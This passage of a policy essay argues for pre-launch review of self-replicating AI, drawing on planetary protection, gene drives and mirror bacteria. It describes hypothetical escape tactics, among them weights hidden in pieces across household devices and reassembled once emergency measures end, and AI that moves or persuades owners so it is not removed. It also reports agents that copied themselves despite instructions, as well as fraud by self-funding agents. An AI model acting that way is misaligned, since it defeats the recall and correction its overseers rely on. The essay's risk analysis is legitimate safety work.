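Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. Containment stops it from operating, usually by denying it computers, networks or power. If copies remain, the threat can return when people restore those services. He describes an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors news reports and reassembles the AI when they indicate that the emergency measures are ending. If ten copies restarted under the conditions of the earlier example, the chance that they would all die out again would be about 3 in 100 million.

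Dormant copies of an AI resemble bacterial spores, but they make removal harder than spores do on Mars. McKay's clean-up plan relies on spores staying dormant without water and warmth, whereas an AI's designers, or the AI itself, could choose the signal that wakes a dormant copy. Gruetzemacher's scenario is hypothetical and would require the AI to gain access to many devices. Still, because of this possibility, finding no active copies on a network would not prove that a recall had worked. Gruetzemacher says that replacing the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he thinks people would be unlikely to do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

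### AI that resists recall and AI that accepts it

A microbe can be hard to kill, but it cannot plan to avoid removal. Even Conficker, an ordinary computer worm, made itself harder to remove by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites. An AI could do much more, such as moving when it detected a search or persuading a computer's owner to leave it running. The removal rate in the birth-death calculation would then fall as the AI became more capable, even if defenders worked just as hard.

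Unlike a wild microbe, an AI can be built to accept limits. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested AI agents with an explicit instruction not to use a computer cluster's resources. The Claude models it tested stopped copying themselves entirely. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90 per cent without the instruction.

Partial obedience might not be enough. If the AI worm in the example cut back by the same proportion as o4-mini, its copying rate would fall from 0.28 to about 0.06 a day. If only 5 per cent of copies were removed each day, the population would still grow, though it would take about eight weeks to double. The people running the test also gave the agents the instruction directly. A copy many generations after a launch might have different notes from its ancestor, or someone might have changed its instructions.

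Cadotte proposes setting rules before deployment for copying a model, including who may copy it, what each copy inherits and what resources each copy may acquire. He compares these rules to the human body's controls on cell growth, which usually work but can fail, as they do in cancer.

Recall itself can make those failures more common. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause the next infection, and Cadotte expects safeguards against self-copying AI to have the same effect. Suppose a stop command worked on all but 1,000 of a million copies. The rest would be copies that had not received the command or had ignored it. If they had ignored it, sending it again would not stop them. If they then doubled every three days, there would be a million again within a month, and if they passed on the fault, none of the million would respond to the command.

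## What is at stake and what waiting costs

Planetary protection guards mostly against harm to science, and its caution seems to sacrifice little, since waiting mainly means more expensive missions and slower exploration. A self-replicating AI could do far more harm, but people also expect far greater benefits from AI than from an unsterilised lander. How much would be lost by delaying depends on how many of those benefits require a system that nobody can recall.

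### Harm to a planet and harm to people

Earth microbes on Mars would not hurt anyone on Earth, but a self-copying AI would run among the computers that people use for work, money and medical care. The 2017 worm NotPetya gives an idea of the danger. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, yet it infected every Windows computer in an American hospital network. It also nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but one backup in Ghana survived because of a power cut.

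An AI that has to pay for its own computers needs a steady income, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such an agent may find crime more profitable than honest work, even if its developer meant it to be harmless. Replication could make this worse. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 copies turn to fraud and double in number every month, while the other 990 earn just enough to keep running. After ten months there would be about 10,000 fraudulent copies and 990 honest ones.

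These differences strengthen the case for restraint, but the malware already on the internet weakens it. Mars may be pristine, so a single contaminated drill could ruin evidence that exists nowhere else. The internet already has millions of infected devices, so one more worm might add little harm.

People can also repair much of the damage that worms do by restoring data from backups and replacing computers. An AI that nobody can recall might therefore do only temporary harm. Similarly, the Conficker worm stayed on nearly a million computers for years but posed much less danger once its makers could no longer send it orders. Cleaning up Mars, however, could not bring back an extinct species, and restoring backups would not help if people permanently lost control of AI.

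### GovAI's estimates of worm damage

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried to estimate the harm from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They think the main obstacle for attackers is writing an "elite exploit", their term for a program that can take control of a computer remotely, without its user doing anything, and that works on more than 10 million machines. NotPetya and WannaCry both used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked weeks earlier.

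Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, invited 33 cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to take a survey. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round that winter. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

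Participants estimated the damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress. They then estimated it assuming that open-weight models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit within three months. The table gives the median estimates.

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage | About 12%, rising to 41% with AI help | About 5%, rising to 15% with AI help |
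| Expected damage from the first major worm, without AI progress | $2.4 billion (90% range: $0.47–12 billion) | $1 billion (90% range: $0.11–7.8 billion) |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion with AI help | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion with AI help |

The totals in the last row are probably too high. Only two worms of this kind caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, an average of very roughly $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the participants' starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. They put more weight on their other methods, including a model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. They use that model to estimate that AI help would add about $1–10 billion a year.

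None of these figures estimates the harm from launching a self-replicating AI. The study covers worms that human attackers write with AI, but not worms that rewrite themselves after release. An AI that adapted could be harder to stop, but most people who want to launch such an AI do not intend to destroy data. The study also counts only economic losses, and its experts were people the researchers could easily reach.

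AI has also advanced faster than the participants expected. Their median forecasts for when AI would give hackers this much help ranged from 2029 to 2032. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for an earlier Claude model.

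The survey also compared publishing the weights of a model with these abilities to two alternatives. The company could keep the model on its own computers, with safeguards against misuse, or give selected defenders four months' access before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but participants disagreed widely about how much. Some expected skilled attackers to get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Others thought four months was too short for defenders to fix so many flaws, or argued that eventually publishing the weights would undo much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti do not say which policy is best, partly because safeguards can also hinder defenders.

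### Which benefits would have to wait

A company can provide most of the benefits people expect from AI, such as faster medical research or cheaper software, through a hosted model that it can switch off if something goes wrong. Postponing the launch of a system that cannot be recalled would therefore not take away any of these benefits.

Some benefits require copies that the developer cannot withdraw. The Human Rights Foundation looks forward to AI agents that run on a person's own device, where companies and governments cannot watch them. Such agents are a reason to value open weights, but they do not need to copy themselves onto anyone else's computer, and their owners can turn them off.

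A few people want agents that nobody can stop. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people experienced in deploying agents on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many independent computers, or inside sealed sections of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. According to *Sovereign Agents* (2026), not even the person who put a program on a blockchain can change or end it unless its code allows that.

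The main motive Hu and colleagues found was distrust of people. Investors may prefer an agent that holds the keys to its own funds, because no human manager can steal the money. Some interviewees wanted protection from censorship, and one pointed out that an agent can keep carrying out a policy after the people who set it have left. According to Noema, the Cypherpunks, programmers who built privacy tools in the 1990s, already believed that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes giving an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of a social media account to prove that it was acting on its own. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason, making money.

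Most of these aims require only that no single person can take over or stop the agent. Suppose nine people in different countries hold keys, and any six of them together can shut it down. The agent could still be recalled, but no dishonest manager could seize it and no one government could easily silence it. One interviewee suggested that a group of this kind could freeze an agent. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it keeps humans in central control, but that objection is much weaker when control is divided.

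If nobody can stop a system, neither can the people it harms. In 2016, stopping one rogue program called The DAO required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum blockchain network, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. Agents can also pick up false beliefs. In an experiment called Spore.fun, strangers flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a digital token until the agent believed it owned the token. An agent that nobody can correct may keep acting on such a mistake.

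The strongest argument for an unstoppable AI is probably that a government could be powerful enough to pressure every keyholder. Even then, people could keep copies of a model on their own devices and pass them on by hand. Self-replication would help only if everyone willing to keep a copy had lost theirs.

Interstellar work does not require a system that cannot be recalled, since a distant probe can still obey an order to stop when the order reaches it. The only extra benefit of a probe that cannot be recalled is that it would carry on if humanity died out or changed its mind. Someone might want that as insurance but would have little reason to hurry. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the nearest stars are about 400 years away, so a ten-year delay would lengthen the wait by only about 2.5 per cent.

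Existing projects provide less independence than their makers advertise. In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced an AI that could pay its own running costs and replicate without a human. The software, Conway Research's *Automaton*, gives each agent a digital wallet and lets it edit its own code and, if it succeeds, fund and start a "child". But the agents run on Conway's cloud service and use models such as Claude and GPT, so Conway or the model providers could cut them off. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Sigil that such autonomy lengthens the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning people have less chance to correct it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that many supposedly sovereign agents still depend on central providers.

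### If someone else will launch anyway

Restraint may seem pointless if other people are going to launch, because anyone who holds back would give up the benefits without preventing the harm. In Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls the arrival of self-sustaining AI agents "inevitable". He has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release swarms of such agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe.

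The spread of open-weight models makes his prediction more plausible. In *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark describes a prototype worm that researchers from the University of Toronto and elsewhere built around a 2025 open-weight model. The model fits on a single data-centre processor, and the worm runs it on the machines it captures, so no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account. In tests, the worm found a weakness, exploited it and copied itself in about 37 per cent of attempts, using ready-made tools for the copying.

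Preventing every launch is therefore probably impossible. Qu and colleagues write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Ball predicts that somebody will launch self-replicating AI, but he does not advise it. He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push useful agents into crime, and he would rather give agents traceable identities and shut the criminal ones out of the economy. But he also suspects that people will one day see deliberate releases as crimes or "grave sins".

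A later launch may also do less harm. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that, for widely used software, 90 per cent of patches reach users within two weeks to three months. They expect defenders to benefit further after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old programs with ones that AI has checked before release. A year's delay could leave a replicator with fewer computers to break into, unless its hacking skills improved just as fast.

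One person's decision not to launch a self-replicating AI does most to reduce the number of copies when defenders can contain them, because every avoided launch then helps. If copies are multiplying unchecked, one fewer launch only slows their growth slightly. It could still matter, because an AI that differs from the others might survive a clean-up that removed them.

Responsibility also matters. A doctor who poisons a patient cannot excuse it by saying that a colleague would have done the same. Buterin has criticised this kind of excuse in AI development more generally. RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him describing work that someone else would do two months later anyway, where the main difference is that "you get to be the one at the top".

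Someone who cares only about results may not accept that reply, but would still need to be very sure that others will launch to justify launching at once. In the earlier worked example, launching at once was worth 45 and waiting for a reliable test was worth 85.5. If someone else launches the same system untested at the end of the delay, the result is worth 40.5. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of such a launch is above 90 per cent. The calculation counts everyone's benefits equally, so it will not persuade a developer who mainly wants to be first. It also does not stop a rival who misjudges the danger.

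Some people may want to launch agents as a defence. Clark suggests that humans may need to release agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones, and Ball thinks there is a plausible case for more open-weight models for self-defence. But defensive agents could do much of this work on computers whose owners had agreed to run them, and the agents' makers could keep the ability to stop them.

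### What people could learn by waiting

The option-value argument for a delay holds only if people would learn something from it. Waiting may still be justified if people use the time to prepare. In the worked example, waiting would be better even without new knowledge if defenders could meanwhile cut the possible loss by more than a tenth. Clark reports that about 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government in 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development, because society may need time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

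Developers also have a good deal to learn. Conway Research gives every agent a rule never to harm people and passes it on to each copy, but nobody knows how well such a rule would hold after hundreds of generations, especially if breaking it were profitable. Developers could test this in a sealed network, where they could also practise a recall and check whether it removed every copy. They could also run agents on a hosted model to see whether honest work covers the agents' costs, and the provider could cut the agents off if it did not.

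Tests like these could take weeks or months, whereas a new mission to Mars takes years. If Ball is right that launches of self-replicating AI are coming, developers have a further reason to wait, since they could learn from how the early replicators behave without adding another. Hu and colleagues found that people who deployed agents often failed to anticipate the problems they met.

Short tests provide less evidence about what a replicator would do over many years, as its copies adapt and the world around them changes. Developers could run copies faster in a simulation, but they would have to guess how future criminals, defenders and other AI systems would behave.

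## Rules for launching what cannot be recalled

Rules modeled on planetary protection would require permits for launches rather than ban them. Officials would sort launches by where the copies could spread, cap the total risk, review each launch beforehand and relax the rules as they learned more. The cap is the hardest part to apply to AI because there is no agreed way to estimate the risk of a launch.

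### Translating planetary protection part by part

COSPAR bases its requirements partly on a mission's destination, so a lander that needs little more than paperwork for the Moon would need a spore count for Mars. For AI, the destination is the set of computers that copies could reach and use. A classification might look like this:

| Type of release | Who could stop the copies | Possible requirement |
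|---|---|---|
| Copies in a sealed network | The network's owner | A check that the network is closed |
| Agents that depend on a hosted model | The model's provider | Practice at finding and closing the agents' accounts |
| Copies with their own weights, on computers whose owners agreed | Those owners | A drill that removes every copy |
| Copies with their own weights, free to spread across the internet | Possibly nobody | Outside review and a share of the risk budget, or refusal |
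| Self-copying space probes | The makers, if the probes obey | Outside review and a limit on parts the probes cannot make |

These classes would be less stable than COSPAR's because an AI could move itself into a riskier class by finding a gap in a sealed network, whereas a lander on the Moon cannot move itself to Mars. The classes would also go out of date. Better spacecraft do not change the conditions on Mars, but a cheap device that cannot run a capable model this year may be able to run one next year. A developer who publishes weights cannot name the destination at all, because other people will later choose where to run them.

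It would also be hard to show by testing that a launch stays within its risk budget. Suppose governments accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that launches over the next ten years would cause a catastrophe, the same figure COSPAR chose for contamination in 1969. If they expected 50 launches, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 50,000. When n independent trials produce no harm, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. A thousand harmless trials would therefore support a limit of about 3 in 1,000, and a limit of 1 in 50,000 would require about 150,000 harmless trials. Each trial would also have to resemble a real launch, but a sealed network cannot reproduce the whole internet, and a capable AI may notice that it is in a test.

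Mars planners disagreed enormously about the chance of growth, but they shared a formula and knew which measurements would improve it. AI developers have neither. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. It concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. Two honest developers could put the risk of the same launch at one in a million and one in a hundred, and a regulator would have no accepted way to decide between them.

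Competition also works against a shared risk budget. Under such a budget, when one actor takes a large risk, less is left for everyone else. Anthropic allows for reasoning in the other direction, which it calls marginal risk analysis. It can argue that its own models may add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models impose anyway, and this argument is easier to make when others take more risk. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on it. But if every developer reasoned this way, nobody would keep the total risk within a limit.

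Regulators could instead do what COSPAR did in 1984 and set limits that inspectors can check. They might cap the number of copies, require each copy to expire on a fixed date, or ask for a recall drill that removes every copy from a test network. As with spore counts, the limits would still rest on a guess about the risk.

Review before launch is easier to apply to AI, and AI companies already do some of it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any risk report that covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The reviewers publish their views, which can embarrass the company, but they cannot stop it because Anthropic's chief executive and another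 company officer make the final decision. Nobody reviews the plans of a hobbyist who downloads a model and turns it into a replicator.

The last part is a restriction that lapses. A measurement of Martian soil remains useful for the next mission, but a test of one AI model may reveal little about its successor. It would therefore make more sense for the restriction to end for each design that passes its tests, and to return if the developer changes the model, than to end for all self-replicating AI at once.

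### Gene drives

Biologists have faced a closer version of this problem with gene drives, which are genetic elements inherited more often than ordinary genes. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring. A drive based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

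If q is the drive's share of a population's gene copies, if the copying always works and if carriers are as healthy as other animals, the share in the next generation is

q′ = 1 − (1 − q)².

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1 per cent reaches 2 per cent after one generation, 15 per cent after four and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1 per cent. Keeping the release small therefore offers little protection, as with AI copies that double every day.

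People would release a gene drive on purpose and for a good reason, unlike microbes on a Mars lander. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and a drive that suppressed the mosquitoes that carry it might save many of them. Waiting could therefore mean more deaths, a trade-off that never arose in planetary protection. The places where a drive would spread also have residents, unlike Mars. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for caution with gene drives and said that researchers should, where appropriate, seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities before a release. A self-replicating AI would also raise the question of consent, because it would run on other people's computers.

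Geneticists have also designed gene drives that limit their own spread. In a daisy-chain drive, element C helps B to spread and B helps A, but nothing helps C, so C gradually disappears from the population. B then loses its advantage, and later A does too. The nearest AI equivalent is a replicator that depends on something it cannot copy, such as a hosted model or a limited supply of access keys. Other gene drives spread only if carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so people could reverse a release by adding enough wild animals to push the share below that threshold.

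These limits can fail. A rare rearrangement of DNA might let an element in the daisy chain drive itself, and an AI might find another model or steal more keys. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed using CRISPR drives to alter wild populations. As a remedy, they suggested a reversal drive that would spread through the same population and overwrite the first. Researchers have since halted or deleted drives in caged fruit flies. But a reversal drive is another replicator, it leaves some engineered DNA behind, and it cannot undo ecological damage already done. Antivirus programs that spread from computer to computer to remove a rogue AI would have the same drawbacks.

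Gene drive research offers a useful model of testing in stages, from the laboratory to large cages to isolated sites. However, a cage trial of an unrestricted drive can be reversed, while even a small outdoor release may not be, so a field trial can't be relied on to stay small. A developer who moves an unrestricted AI replicator from a sealed network to the internet would likewise go from a reversible test to one that may be irreversible.

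### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create a self-replicating organism called a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms for their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. The scientists warned that it might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They thought the ability to create one was at least a decade away.

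Several of the 38 scientists had worked towards mirror life, so they were giving up their own project. They also placed the restriction earlier than planetary protection does. COSPAR lets agencies build and fly a lander once it is clean enough. These scientists wanted to restrict making mirror life as well as releasing it, because it could replicate and harm most life on Earth, and they didn't trust any laboratory containment to last. People make mistakes, and someone could steal the organism or remove its built-in safeguards.

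A ban on creation is easier to apply to mirror bacteria than to AI, because researchers have a recognisable point at which to stop. They can keep making mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, and stop well before making a living cell, though some chemists worry that a wide ban would hamper that work. An AI, however, acquires the skills of self-replication along with ordinary programming skills. By 2026, models that could copy themselves in laboratory conditions were already available to download. It was too late to ban their creation, so any rule for them has to govern what people do with them.

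### When one mistaken actor is enough

The biologists who renounced mirror life were trying to stop everyone from creating it, because a single laboratory that went ahead could make the others' restraint useless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everybody. Even if all of them mean well, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

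Suppose a self-replicating AI is dangerous and ten developers could launch it. Each studies it independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one launches is about 40 per cent. With a hundred developers it is more than 99 per cent. To reduce the chance of a launch by any of the ten to 5 per cent, each would need an error rate of about half a per cent.

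Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by sharing their evidence, holding a vote or leaving the decision to a common authority. Requiring even two of the ten developers to judge the system safe before a launch would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. Requiring six would reduce it to about 3 in a million.

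Those figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together 5 per cent of the time, and voting would achieve nothing. A review panel therefore needs people who use different methods, and it should not give every member a veto without good reason. If each of ten reviewers had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, requiring unanimity would block 40 per cent of safe launches.

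Planetary protection has largely avoided the unilateralist's curse because few organisations can reach another planet. A rule that makes each potential launcher slightly more careful achieves less as more people become able to launch a self-replicating AI.

### The tardigrades on the Moon

Even with few actors, one release went undeclared. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, launched on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon that April. It carried a digital library from the American Arch Mission Foundation. In August the public learned that the foundation had added several thousand dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dormant state. The foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, said it had not told SpaceIL about them because space agencies dislike last-minute changes.

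The tardigrades probably did little harm. They cannot revive without water, and in 2021 researchers who fired tardigrades from a gas gun concluded that those on Beresheet were unlikely to have survived the crash. The rules for the Moon mainly required an honest account of what was aboard, not a sterile lander, and a small private group evaded that requirement by not disclosing the tardigrades.

No government appears to have penalised anyone over the SpaceIL mission. Israel was responsible for SpaceIL under the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty sets no penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, concentrates on hazards such as collisions and may lack the expertise to check for microbes. NASA has that expertise but can regulate private missions only under contract. Afterwards, in July 2020, NASA loosened its rules for the Moon as it prepared for crewed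 landings. It moved most of the lunar surface into its least restrictive category but kept extra record-keeping for the shadowed polar craters and historic sites. Years later, American officials were still debating which agency should supervise private missions once they are in space.

A rule for AI launches would be harder to enforce than planetary protection rules. Every spacecraft leaves on a rocket, so governments can inspect it before launch, and an inspector could in principle have found the tardigrades aboard the Beresheet lander. But someone could start a self-copying AI at home. The closest equivalents to launch sites are the companies that host models and rent out computing power, but a replicator that carries its own weights could spread without either.

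### Red lines and the EU code

Several international statements already oppose self-replicating AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. At a summit in Seoul two months later, 27 countries and the European Union said that autonomous replication without "explicit human approval or permission" could pose severe risks. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, giving self-replication as one example.

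The difference in wording between Beijing and Seoul affects deliberate launches. Someone who launches a replicator could claim to have approved every future copy in advance. The Seoul wording does not clearly exclude that claim, but the Beijing proposal does, because it would require human assistance as well as approval. None of the statements is legally binding.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more force. Signing it is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that people will lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists self-replication among the possible causes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a Californian law, defines this risk in a very similar way but omits self-replication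 from its list of causes. Its highest level of concern, though, includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which describes much of what a successful replicator would do. OpenAI calls most of its levels for this kind of risk exploratory.

The code governs companies that develop advanced models. It would do little about a private individual who launched a replicator built from a smaller model, although that may be the more likely kind of launch.

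### Have AI companies loosened their own rules?

According to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules on self-replication during the same twelve months that Palisade's measured success rate rose. The companies' own documents support the claim that they relaxed the rules, but not the claim about when they did so.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. Live in the Future dates the complete removal of that threshold to February 2026, but most of the change came in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique, says the version released that month mentioned autonomous replication only in a parenthetical note. The July 2026 version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes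 settings and one for automated research. None is specifically about self-replication. The threshold for misaligned AI covers sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later catastrophe, but Anthropic explains that this would generally mean sabotage nobody notices. A worm that was detected but could not be removed might therefore not count.

Anthropic also changed what it promises to do alone. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, provided it has a clear lead. The worry about competition is reasonable, but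 it does little to justify launching a replicator, because no company needs one to keep up.

OpenAI made its change in April 2025, a month before the twelve months began. It had previously tracked replication for every major model as part of a risk called "model autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category, which means that OpenAI studies the risk but has set no threshold that would block a release. The framework's listed response to progress in this area is to make it a tracked category.

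Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A replicator that nobody could recall might meet the last criterion more easily than most dangers. OpenAI said it did not track replication because its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is a doomed approach. He has a point, since even under the weak precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, an incomplete account of a serious threat is a poor reason to postpone a cheap safeguard.

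Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, in May 2024, set a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in February 2025 and relied instead on levels for hacking, AI research and the kind of reasoning that could help a model escape human control.

Rules on hacking now cover part of the risk from self-replicating AI. OpenAI's research category excludes harm that depends on a capability the company already tracks, so a replicator that spread by breaking into computers would fall under its cybersecurity rules. Those rules have already led OpenAI to pause some work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold,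 and that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form of training on the company's latest models and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had reached the threshold, and announced that proof only in September, in *Path to Astra*.

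Google has also kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google can still widen access later.

Thresholds based on hacking ability would miss a replicator that earned money and rented its own servers. They also apply only to what a company releases, so they cannot stop someone from launching a replicator built from already public weights.

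### The case against a special rule

Much of what people fear from self-replicating AI is already a crime. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that he meant to spread quietly. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, but because an administrator could fake the answer, Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that computers across the early internet filled with copies and slowed to a halt. He tried to send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged for them to arrive in time. In 1990 a court convicted him under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them.

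Someone who launched an AI that broke into other people's computers could face the same charge, and most countries have similar laws. A new rule could add to these laws by applying before launch. Criminal law deters people by threatening to punish them afterwards, which works badly against someone who sincerely believes the launch is safe, as Morris did. Punishment also cannot repair the harm, and after a great enough disaster there might be no working court to hold a trial. A new rule could also cover an AI that pays for its own servers under an honest contract, which might break no computer-crime law however hard it was to stop.

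A badly written rule could do more harm than having no rule. Companies routinely have software start extra copies of itself when demand rises, and AI agents often create other agents to share a task. A ban on AI that "can replicate" might cover any good programming model, since one that can set up a server for a customer can probably set up a server for itself. Live in the Future similarly argues that the skills that make a model valuable also let it copy itself. Such a ban would burden ordinary developers while doing little to stop people who ignored it. It could also hold back the defensive agents that might be needed to remove a hostile replicator.

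A narrower rule would allow AI that can copy itself and regulate only its launch. Developers could let AI copy itself on computers whose owners had agreed, once someone had shown in a drill that they could remove every copy. Any other launch would need approval from reviewers independent of the developer and of one another, who would refuse unless the developer could show why the benefit required a system that nobody could stop. This would place the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement does, but only for the few releases that remove the chance to correct a mistake. The rule would not stop a determined person with a downloaded model, but it would give hosting companies and cloud providers a clear reason to refuse that person's business and allow officials to act before the copies had begun to spread.
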